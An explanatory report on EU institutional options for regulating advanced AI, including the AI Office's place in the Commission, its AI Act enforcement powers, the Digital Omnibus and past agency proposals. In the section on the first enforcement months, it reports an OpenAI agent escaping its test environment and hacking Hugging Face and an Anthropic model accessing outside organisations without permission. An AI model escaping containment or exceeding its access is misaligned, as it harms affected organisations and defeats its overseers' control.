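# Independent decentralised agencies as regulators of advanced AI

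## What is an independent decentralised agency?

An independent decentralised agency is a public regulator outside the central institutions of government, with its own staff, budget and legal identity. It decides cases without orders from politicians. The European Union has such an agency for parts of the securities markets and created another in 2024 to fight money laundering, but it has none for artificial intelligence. The AI Office supervises the most capable AI models on the European market. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and researchers disagree about whether its job should move to a separate body. The United States has a similar debate, under tighter constraints since the Supreme Court ruled against independent agencies.

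"Decentralised" describes where a body sits in the structure of government and "independent" describes who can give it orders, so a body can easily be one without being the other.

### What regulators do, and the forms they take

Regulators do some mix of four jobs: writing detailed rules under a broader law, supervising the companies those rules cover, investigating when something looks wrong, and imposing sanctions. The Commission does most of this under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It decides which companies fall under that law, requests information from them, inspects them, and can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover (20 percent for repeat offences), according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

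Many public bodies work alongside regulators but have no regulatory powers themselves. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) outlines four roles that a new AI institution could take: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. The coordinator would mostly help other bodies align their work and avoid duplication, so it would hardly count as a regulator.

If a legislature wants someone to do all four regulatory jobs for AI, the simplest choice is a unit inside the executive, such as a ministry department or the AI Office, whose staff answer to a political head. A second choice is an executive agency, which has its own name and management but still works under political direction. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is one. The term is narrower in the EU, where a glossary from the European Union Agency for Railways describes an executive agency as a body that manages EU programmes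 for the Commission, under the Commission's "own control and responsibility".

Ministers, presidents and the European Commission cannot direct an independent agency's decisions or dismiss its leaders at will. The legislature can also rely on a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds and that makes and enforces rules for the industry under a public regulator's supervision. FINRA does this for American securities brokers.

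*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) sets out three designs for AI enforcement at EU level: a department of the Commission, an agency at arm's length from it, and a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or several agencies. The paper favours the hybrid on the grounds that it would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. It lists the Commission's reduced control, oversight and day-to-day management as the drawback of an arm's-length agency, but people who want AI enforcement kept away from politics would see this as the agency's main advantage.

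### What "decentralised" means in the EU

In EU usage, a decentralised agency is an EU body that is decentralised only in the sense that it sits outside the central institutions. *EU agencies going global*, an academic overview, defines these agencies as bodies under European public law that are separate from the EU institutions, with their own legal personality, some administrative and financial autonomy, and clearly specified tasks. The term is misleading, because anyone who hears it for the first time will probably think it refers to moving power from Brussels to the member states. Koenig, in *Executive agencies of the European Commission*, treats it as part of the "lingo" of the European institutions.

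A decentralised agency can take over powers from national authorities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies directly, and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise 40 large financial groups. Bruegel notes that both can bypass national regulators. The EU already supervises the most capable AI models, so a new agency would take over that role from another European body.

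The misreading has some basis, though, because the agencies are spread across the member states and each national government normally has a seat on the board.

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU agencies for the 2024 financial year* (2025) counts 33 decentralised agencies. They range from the European Institute for Gender Equality, with 44 staff, to the border agency Frontex, with 2,545. All of them exist for an indefinite period, whereas the six executive agencies have fixed terms. According to the EU Agencies Network's *Who our members are*, ordinary EU legislation creates the decentralised agencies, while the Treaties create the EU institutions. Legislators can therefore abolish an agency without amending the Treaties.

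Decentralised agencies differ in how much power they have over companies. Many mainly advise. The European Food Safety Authority, for example, assesses risks in food and gives its opinions to the Commission and national governments, which decide what to do. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can investigate credit rating agencies and fine them. Binding powers, such as ESMA's, allow an agency to issue decisions that companies must obey. For an AI regulator, they would include the power to demand information, order corrective action, withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines.

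### How to check a statute for independence

Much of an agency's independence is set out in its founding law, which anyone can look up.

The first feature to look for in an independent agency is legal personality, the capacity to act, own property, sue and be sued in one's own name. This alone does not make a regulator independent. The EU's executive agencies, for example, have legal personality but remain under the Commission's control. The next feature to look for is a ban on instructions, a clause that forbids the regulator's leaders to seek or take orders from any government, EU institution or company. Without one, a separate legal body may be little more than a ministry department.

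Then there are the leaders themselves. Who appoints them, for how long, and on what grounds can someone remove them? The EU has a template for this, the Common Approach, which the Parliament, the Commission and the Council (where national governments sit) negotiated for decentralised agencies. The text is in the Council of the European Union's *Evaluation of European Union agencies* (2012). It is not legally binding and it allows exceptions, but it shows what a standard agency looks like:

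- The management board has one member from each member state and two from the Commission, and where appropriate one whom the Parliament designates and a few stakeholders.
- The board appoints the director by a two-thirds majority, from a shortlist that the Commission draws up.
- The board can extend the director's term once, after an evaluation.
- The board can dismiss the director, again by two thirds, for misconduct, unsatisfactory performance, or recurring or serious irregularities.

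That last item is a fairly loose form of for-cause removal, a rule that leaders can lose their posts only for stated reasons. "Unsatisfactory performance" is open to interpretation, and if a director displeased enough governments, two thirds of the board could judge the year's results unsatisfactory. The Commission also has influence, because only someone on its shortlist can become director. An agency set up this way has some independence from the Commission but is rather close to the national governments.

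An agency's funding can strengthen or weaken its independence. Of the 43 agencies and similar bodies that the European Court of Auditors examined for 2024, 31 were funded almost entirely by the EU budget. Eight, including ESMA, received part of their income from fees and other contributions, and four received all of it from these sources. A regulator that depends on the general budget is exposed to political pressure from the legislators who vote on that budget each year. Industry fees reduce this exposure, but they can make the regulator dependent on the companies it supervises unless the law sets the fees and makes them compulsory.

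Under the Common Approach, the director normally hires staff, using powers delegated by the board. During the start-up phase, however, the Commission is in charge. It can second its own staff to the new agency and appoint an interim director, who would in principle be a Commission official. A European AI agency on this model would probably spend its first months, when habits form, under the control of the institution it was supposed to be independent of.

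An independent agency's decisions can usually be overturned only by a board of appeal, which is a panel within the agency, and then by the courts. If a minister could reverse them, the agency's other protections would be much weaker. The Common Approach urges great care in recruiting panel members from the agency's own staff or management board, because a panel of colleagues may not look impartial.

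### Independence on paper and in practice

Everything on that checklist concerns formal independence, the protection from political direction that a regulator's founding law gives it. Actual independence is how far the regulator makes decisions in practice without direction from politicians or industry. A regulator can have one without the other. A minister with no legal power over a regulator can still put informal pressure on its director, who may go along with it in the hope of a future job. Conversely, a department inside a ministry can be independent in practice if its professional tradition is so strong that politicians leave it alone.

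Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for results. Bruegel cites a 2010 study by Ma, who found that substantive independence improved the enforcement of competition law. The effect disappeared where governments had granted independence only on paper and kept some political control, and a 2015 study by Guidi confirmed this. Bruegel also notes that empirical evidence in the field is limited because regulators in different countries are hard to compare.

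Novelli and colleagues cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their parent. Such ties will not appear in a statute, so to find them one has to look at how the regulator has decided awkward cases, where its staff came from and where they went afterwards.

Bruegel collects several explanations from political science for why governments make agencies independent. Independence can shield enforcement from the electoral cycle and make it more credible. Agencies are more likely than governments to employ people with the necessary technical skills, and their plans are not supposed to change when the government does. A less flattering explanation is that agencies work as "lightning rods" that draw the blame for unpopular decisions away from elected officials. A government with only that motive needs a regulator that the public believes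 is independent, even if it is not.

### Autonomy, legitimacy, judicial review and insulation

Arguments about independent regulators tend to mix up four things that are worth keeping apart.

Autonomy is about who can direct the regulator. The checklist above gives the formal answer, and the regulator's record gives the actual one.

Legitimacy is about why the people and companies under a regulator's authority should accept its decisions. A government can point to an election, but an agency needs another basis, perhaps the law that created it, its expertise, the fairness of its procedures or its results. The economists Maskin and Tirole, whose 2004 work Bruegel draws on, argued that officials who do not answer to voters are more likely to take decisions that benefit society as a whole while hurting particular constituencies. This is a reason to want such officials, but members of those constituencies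 would object to it.

Judicial review covers who can challenge a decision in court and how closely the judges examine it. A court might check only that the regulator followed the procedure and made no obvious error, or it might go through the technical reasoning step by step. Novelli and colleagues argue that the right to contest AI decisions lets companies correct a regulator's mistakes but also lets wealthy companies delay stricter rules.

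Insulation is the degree to which a regulator is cut off from other institutions. It differs from autonomy, which is the degree to which a regulator is free from orders. The United States has openly asked for concessions on the EU's digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs, and a regulator with no link to the trade negotiators would be harder to use as a bargaining chip. But the same regulator might also be late to hear what the security services have learned about a dangerous model.

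### What counts as advanced AI

"Advanced AI" has no single legal definition. The nearest European equivalent is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the Digital Omnibus on AI amended in 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

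The most capable of these models are classed as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the strongest models, either because so many people and products rely on them or because they could foreseeably damage health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Developers of these models have extra duties to test them (including by attacking them on purpose, known as red teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

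A model enters the class if it has "high impact capabilities" according to technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

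The presumption was still in force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Novelli and colleagues saw the opposite problem, that smaller models were becoming powerful enough to matter while staying under the threshold. The Commission can deal with both problems, because the Act lets it change the threshold without a new law and designate individual models below it. Whoever holds these powers largely decides which companies the strictest rules will cover.

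American laws and proposals usually use the term "frontier models". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The law imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

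The federal government has instead set up a voluntary programme. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Under its programme, developers engage with the government before they release a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can work out whether California's law applies by adding up its own training compute, but it cannot work out whether the federal programme covers its model, because the tests are secret.

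## Who supervises advanced AI in the European Union now, and how independent are they?

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models. The AI Act requires the national authorities to act independently but does not require this of the Office, which supervises the richest companies and the most capable models.

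### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, a few months before the EU adopted the AI Act, which the Office enforces. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) makes it part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's equivalent of a ministry for digital policy.

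The Office fails most of the tests for formal independence. It has no legal personality, and its work falls under DG CNECT's annual management plan, so the department sets its priorities. The department also moved officials from other jobs to staff the Office, and most of the remaining money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology. The founding decision doesn't forbid others from giving the Office instructions, and it has no rules on who leads the Office, how long they serve, or on what grounds they can be dismissed.

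The Office has some protection from national governments, because the EU Treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. A German or French minister could not legally order the Office to drop a case. The Office does not have the same protection from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, because it belongs to a department that works for her.

The AI Act takes the same approach. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, quotes the Act's definition of the AI Office as the "Commission's function of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI. A function cannot take its own decisions, so any decision by the AI Office is legally the Commission's. Lawmakers use the two names almost interchangeably. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for example, an explanatory recital gives "the Commission"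 powers over AI in very large online platforms, while the corresponding article gives them to "the AI Office".

Neither the founding decision nor the Digital Omnibus specifies who signs enforcement decisions. The founding decision refers only to the Commission's internal processes, and lists "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission" among the Office's tasks. Normally the 27 commissioners take important decisions together and let a single commissioner or a senior official take routine ones. All 27 would almost certainly decide on a fine against a large AI company, as they do on large competition fines, but probably not on a request for documents. Politicians would therefore decide on a fine prepared by the officials who investigated the company.

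The Office is also responsible for promoting AI. Under its founding decision, it is to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, one of the Office's six units deals with safety and another with regulation and compliance. The other four cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Many ministries also combine promotion and regulation, and separating the two is a common reason for setting up an independent regulator.

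The Office has few enforcement staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 of them in the safety unit. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that oversees the most capable models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two enforcement units together at 71 people, about half of the Office, and reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

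Hiring has also been slow. The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would start work with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Well over a year later, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported a little over 125. The safety unit then had no head, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

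### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. This spares developers 27 separate national investigations, but it also means that no other regulator can enforce those rules if the Commission chooses not to act.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three of them, which the Commission would normally use in this order:

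- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, if the documents are not enough or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

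Before an evaluation or a corrective measure, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum is lower than under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms (6 percent), and its data protection law (4 percent), but it is high enough for a company's board to take seriously.

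The Commission has a lot of discretion in deciding which companies to pursue. Most of the leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted to explain how to comply with the Act. Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and fewer questions than companies that haven't signed. This approach is a sensible use of a small staff, but it depends on judgements about trustworthiness that a company or a politician may try to influence.

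### The first months of enforcement

Developers of the most capable models have had to follow the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the Office discussed with developers how they assessed and reduced systemic risks, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

The Office used its new powers after three weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers. One set covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency and was aimed especially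 at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

Some of the questions followed from events that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The two companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter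 #115* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on that market yet. An independent agency that enforced the same text would have the same problem.

All the enforcement steps reported by late November were requests for information. Several campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking that the Commission be ready to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, and that it build the capacity to check developers' claims about their own models. But four months is a short time for enforcement. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act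 led to a fine within a year, although it had opened proceedings against X within months.

The public statements about enforcement have come from politicians and their spokesmen. Virkkunen announced the first use of the powers in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models. These statements have pushed for stricter enforcement, and there is no public sign that anyone has stopped a case. But a commissioner who wanted the Office to slow down could use the same arrangement just as well.

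### What the Digital Omnibus on AI added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the Office's supervision from models to some of the systems built on them. In the Act's terms, a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the underlying AI it runs on.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Article 75 of the AI Act to give the Office sole authority over two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a model made by the same company or another in its group, such as an AI company's own chatbot. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, or is itself large enough to count as one. If a start-up builds medical software on another company's model, national authorities still supervise the software. They also remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure,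 policing, border control, the courts and parts of finance, even when the model and the system come from the same company.

Articles 75a to 75d give the Office wider powers over these systems than it has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot ask whether the investigation is necessary.

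If a company under investigation offers to change its behaviour, the Office can make the promise binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its promise, or the information the company gave was wrong. If the Office finds a breach, it must adopt a formal decision and can add a fine. To make a company obey, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, which makes it harder to settle a case out of public view.

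Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office does not gain by imposing them. But it can charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation.

For models, the Commission still has to rely on Articles 91 to 93, which let it ask for a model's source code but not search the developer's offices.

The Omnibus is also meant to address the staff shortage. Under a new Article 64(3), the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and a recital mentions permanent personnel with technical expertise. But the clause applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the institutions that set the budget can still decide what is adequate. It specifies no staff numbers or funding. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, more than twice as many as the two enforcement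 units have now.

#### Why governments resisted

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, reported in January that Italy, Germany and other governments thought the plan to give the Office more power would undermine their own regulators. They wanted to limit the Commission's new powers, clarify the division of responsibilities and keep sensitive areas for themselves. The exceptions for police, borders and courts in the final law suggest they got some of what they asked for.

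The Council also changed what the Office must do when it suspects a breach. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares two drafts that Cyprus wrote while it chaired the Council. The first required the Office to open proceedings if it had a reasonable suspicion, while the second let it choose whether to do so. The final law kept that choice, stating that the Office "may adopt a decision to start an investigation" if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

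Discretion makes sense for an office with 71 enforcement staff, which cannot investigate everything and could end up with dozens of trivial cases if it had to open every plausible one. But without a duty to investigate, officials can no longer resist pressure to do nothing by telling a commissioner that the law leaves them no choice. Discretion is therefore safer when nobody can tell investigators how to use it.

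The law does include a weaker safeguard against inaction. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that a system supervised by the Office is breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to look into the matter. The Office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it decides not to act.

### An imaginary case, from suspicion to fine

Suppose a developer called Halden sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. One of its engineers reports, through the Office's whistleblower tool, that the risk assessment Halden sent to Brussels left out tests in which the model broke into well-defended computer networks.

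Officials in the safety unit read the report and decide whether to pursue it. They have limited time, and people outside the Office already disagree about how they should spend it. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, who hopes that the Office will not "waste their energy on niche concerns" and will follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warns the Office against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither statement is improper, but the department turns preferences like these into priorities in its management plan. A commissioner who wanted fewer cases about advanced models could start with that plan, without mentioning Halden.

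The officials decide to draft a request for the missing tests. A senior official could probably approve it, though for a company this size someone would surely tell the commissioner first. Her main influence at this point is over timing. If the EU were in the middle of trade talks with Halden's home country, she might ask the officials to wait a month, and outsiders would find the delay hard to notice.

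Halden sends an incomplete answer, so the Commission orders an evaluation. It may bring in members of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission selected. They get access to the model and repeat the tests. This step leaves the least room for politics, because the model either breaks into the network or does not. But someone still has to choose the experts and the tests, and the result can depend on how hard the experts try to get the model to break in.

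After the model breaks in, Halden now offers to restrict who can use it for security work and to redo its risk assessment. The Commission can accept the offer and make it binding, or reject it and order stronger measures, including withdrawal from the market. Political influence could probably have the most effect on this decision. A settlement would avoid a dispute with Halden and its government but might also be right on the merits, so an outsider would find it very difficult to tell whether it was a good settlement or just a convenient one.

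The Commission decides that the offer is too weak. It orders Halden to reduce the risk and prepares a fine of up to €600 million for the missing information and the faulty assessment. The decision would most likely go to all 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry, who had no part in the investigation and have other interests to protect. Halden can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

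If the investigation also covered Halden's own chatbot, the Office could use the inspection powers in the Digital Omnibus. Halden's turnover of €20 billion is about €55 million a day, so it would face a penalty of up to roughly €2.7 million for each day it refused to let the inspectors in.

An independent agency could follow almost the same procedure, but different people would set the priorities, accept the settlement and vote on the fine.

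### National authorities

The AI Act requires every EU country to designate at least two kinds of authority. Notifying authorities approve the outside bodies that check certain high-risk systems before those systems go on sale. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Many of the rules they will enforce do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

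Article 70 of the Act requires these authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The Digital Omnibus amended the article's paragraph on guidance to companies, but not this requirement. An authority could cite Article 70 if a national minister told it to drop a case against a local company, but an AI Office official given the same instruction by a commissioner would have no equivalent article to cite.

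But the requirement leaves each country to decide how to appoint the authority's leaders and how closely to tie the authority to a ministry. Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, by royal decree in 2023. AESIA has its own legal personality, which the AI Office lacks, but the government attached it to the ministry responsible for digital policy. It would score higher than the AI Office on the checklist for formal independence, but lower than a typical central bank.

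Ireland has also chosen a new body. It planned to have a national AI Office, separate from the Commission's AI Office, by August 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's data protection regulator leads many of the biggest cases under the EU's data protection law. The Irish AI Office will have less to do with the largest AI developers, because the Commission has taken over supervision of their models and most of the systems they build on them.

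Many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming an authority, and a legal duty to act independently has little effect in a country with no authority to carry it out. In March 2026, Marcelin found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points, a role that belongs to the market surveillance authority. The list may understate progress, since a country can choose an authority before the Commission adds it. But on 3 August 2026, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depended on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

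Even countries that have an authority may lack the expertise to examine an advanced model. This is one of the better arguments for examining these models at EU level, and it supports giving the work to the Commission or to a separate EU agency equally.

### The review due in 2029

The AI Act allows for the possibility that the present arrangement will not last. Its *Article 112* requires the European Commission to carry out a series of reviews. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs an upgrade and more resources. By 2 August 2031, it must assess the first years of enforcement and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include a new agency.

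The most important date for this subject is 2 August 2029. By then, and every four years after that, Article 112(3) requires the Commission to report publicly to the Parliament and the Council on how the whole Act is working. The report must examine how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs an agency to fix any weaknesses the Commission finds. If the findings justify it, the Commission should add a proposal to amend the Act.

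The Commission will therefore judge whether to give up part of its own power. The Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal if they disagree with its answer, but under the EU Treaties they generally cannot create an agency until the Commission has proposed one.

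## What would a European AI agency look like, and who has proposed one?

Politicians and researchers have been proposing an EU AI agency since 2017, so the Commission will have many designs to draw on if it concludes in 2029 that the EU needs one. Most of these designs describe a body that advises and coordinates other authorities but cannot give orders to AI companies. Two existing financial agencies, ESMA and AMLA, are better models for a regulator that can investigate and fine developers.

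### Proposals for an advisory agency

The European Parliament made an early call for a European agency for robotics and AI in a February 2017 resolution on robotics. The agency would give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, and the Parliament suggested it might also run a register of advanced robots. The Commission did not think a new agency was necessary, according to *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), and offered instead to set up a high-level advisory body, which became its expert group on AI. France and some other governments also wanted a regulator at EU level.

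SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, proposed a more detailed design in its November 2020 briefing, *A European Agency for AI*. The agency would recommend changes to the law, identify uses of AI that should be off limits, publish guidance and set benchmarks for enforcement. It would also run an alert system for AI risks and help national authorities coordinate their work. Its listed tasks do not include fining companies or giving them orders.

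SHERPA's agency would be structured much like other EU agencies, with a management board, a smaller executive board, an executive director and several expert committees. In its briefing, SHERPA calls for "genuine independence" and suggests guaranteed funding as one way to get it. A less common feature is that the Parliament, with help from an outside expert, would evaluate the agency every five years and could propose abolishing it if it was no longer useful. These reviews would push the agency to stay useful, but they would also give politicians a regular opportunity to threaten it.

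The article by Stahl and colleagues came from the same project, which tested the idea through a stakeholder panel, a focus group and interviews with ten experts. It proposes a body with "mainly soft law powers", meaning non-binding guidance and recommendations. The main argument for it is that regulating AI takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, which one body could bring together. People might also trust a truly independent regulator with the details of companies' algorithms, and it could then issue something like an official quality mark.

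Stahl and colleagues also list arguments against a new agency. It might duplicate the work of existing regulators, burden small companies, expand beyond its original task or end up serving the industry it oversees. It might also falsely assure the public that AI systems are safe and fair, a risk they say grows if nobody faces sanctions for ignoring the rules. This is a strong objection to their own design, because an agency that gives a model a quality mark but can do nothing when the developer later breaks the rules could leave the public worse informed than no agency would.

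### The Parliament's plan for an independent AI Office

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, left enforcement to national authorities and created a European AI Board to coordinate them. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the rapporteurs who led the Parliament's work on the law, proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, the Office would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have been independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council.

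This Office would have had a binding power over regulators rather than companies. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, the Office would have had three months to decide for them. National authorities would still have investigated and fined the companies. Most of the Office's other work would have been supportive, such as training national officials, giving opinions on technical standards, proposing changes to the Act's definition of AI and reporting each year on how the law was working.

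Some businesses liked the plan. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argues that AI systems are complex and opaque, and that a central team of experts from the member states would be well placed to deal with them. The association also hoped that the agency would help small companies understand the rules and find funding. The separate agency would then have combined promotion with regulation, as the AI Office does today.

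Bertuzzi reported that by late February 2023 the rapporteurs had reduced the Office's role in new drafts. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the position the Parliament adopted in June 2023, still describes the Office as an independent EU body based in Brussels. But the Parliament now wanted the Office to "mediate in discussions" when national authorities seriously disagreed. The Office would also have coordinated joint investigations.

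Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains that national governments would have controlled this version of the Office through its management board. The Commission, the EU's data protection supervisor and its agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity would also have had seats. The Office would have been fairly independent of the Commission, but much less so of the governments.

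In November 2023 the Parliament discussed a compromise in which an AI Office would oversee enforcement while the member states carried out its tasks, according to IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023). Two months later the Commission created the present AI Office inside its digital department. The final Act kept the Parliament's name for the body but did not give it legal personality or independence. It also kept the AI Board that the Office was supposed to replace.

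#### Why the final Act dropped the independent version

Cost was probably one reason, since conservative members of the Parliament had objected to an AI agency on those grounds. Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reports that some national governments had resisted the idea too. Governments, whose agreement the Parliament needed to pass the law, had another motive, because a strong central body would have taken decisions away from their own regulators. Bruegel observes that governments have generally been more reluctant than the Parliament to set up independent EU enforcement agencies.

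The job also changed during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so someone would have to supervise the developers directly. The rapporteurs had designed their Office to help national authorities work together, not to supervise developers. The Commission already supervised the largest online platforms and had officials, lawyers and a budget.

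Setting up a unit inside the Commission would also have been faster. Before the Parliament's vote in June 2023, Tudorache told Agence Europe that preparing the Office would take one to two years. A Commission unit could start with officials from other departments, as the AI Office did.

These reasons explain why an agency was hard to get through the negotiations in 2023, when no enforcement system existed and the negotiators were in a hurry. They don't show that the Commission would regulate AI better than an independent body. In 2029 the staff and procedures will already exist, so the EU could move them to an agency instead of building one from scratch. National governments would also have less to lose, because the Commission would be the one giving up power over the largest developers.

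### Inside the Commission, in an agency, or both

In 2024, Novelli and colleagues compared their three designs: a Commission department, an agency, and a hybrid of the two. The Commission had just chosen the department.

The article at first prefers the hybrid, but its recommendations and conclusion propose turning the AI Office into a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, which it describes as potentially more effective. It argues that an agency would be freer from the Commission's political agenda and would have a defined mission and the authority to make binding decisions, which companies could appeal. It also raises the concern that the AI Office is opaque as part of the Commission. The EU's rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold papers to protect companies' commercial interests, and outsiders may struggle to find out how the Office shaped a decision that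 the Commission formally took.

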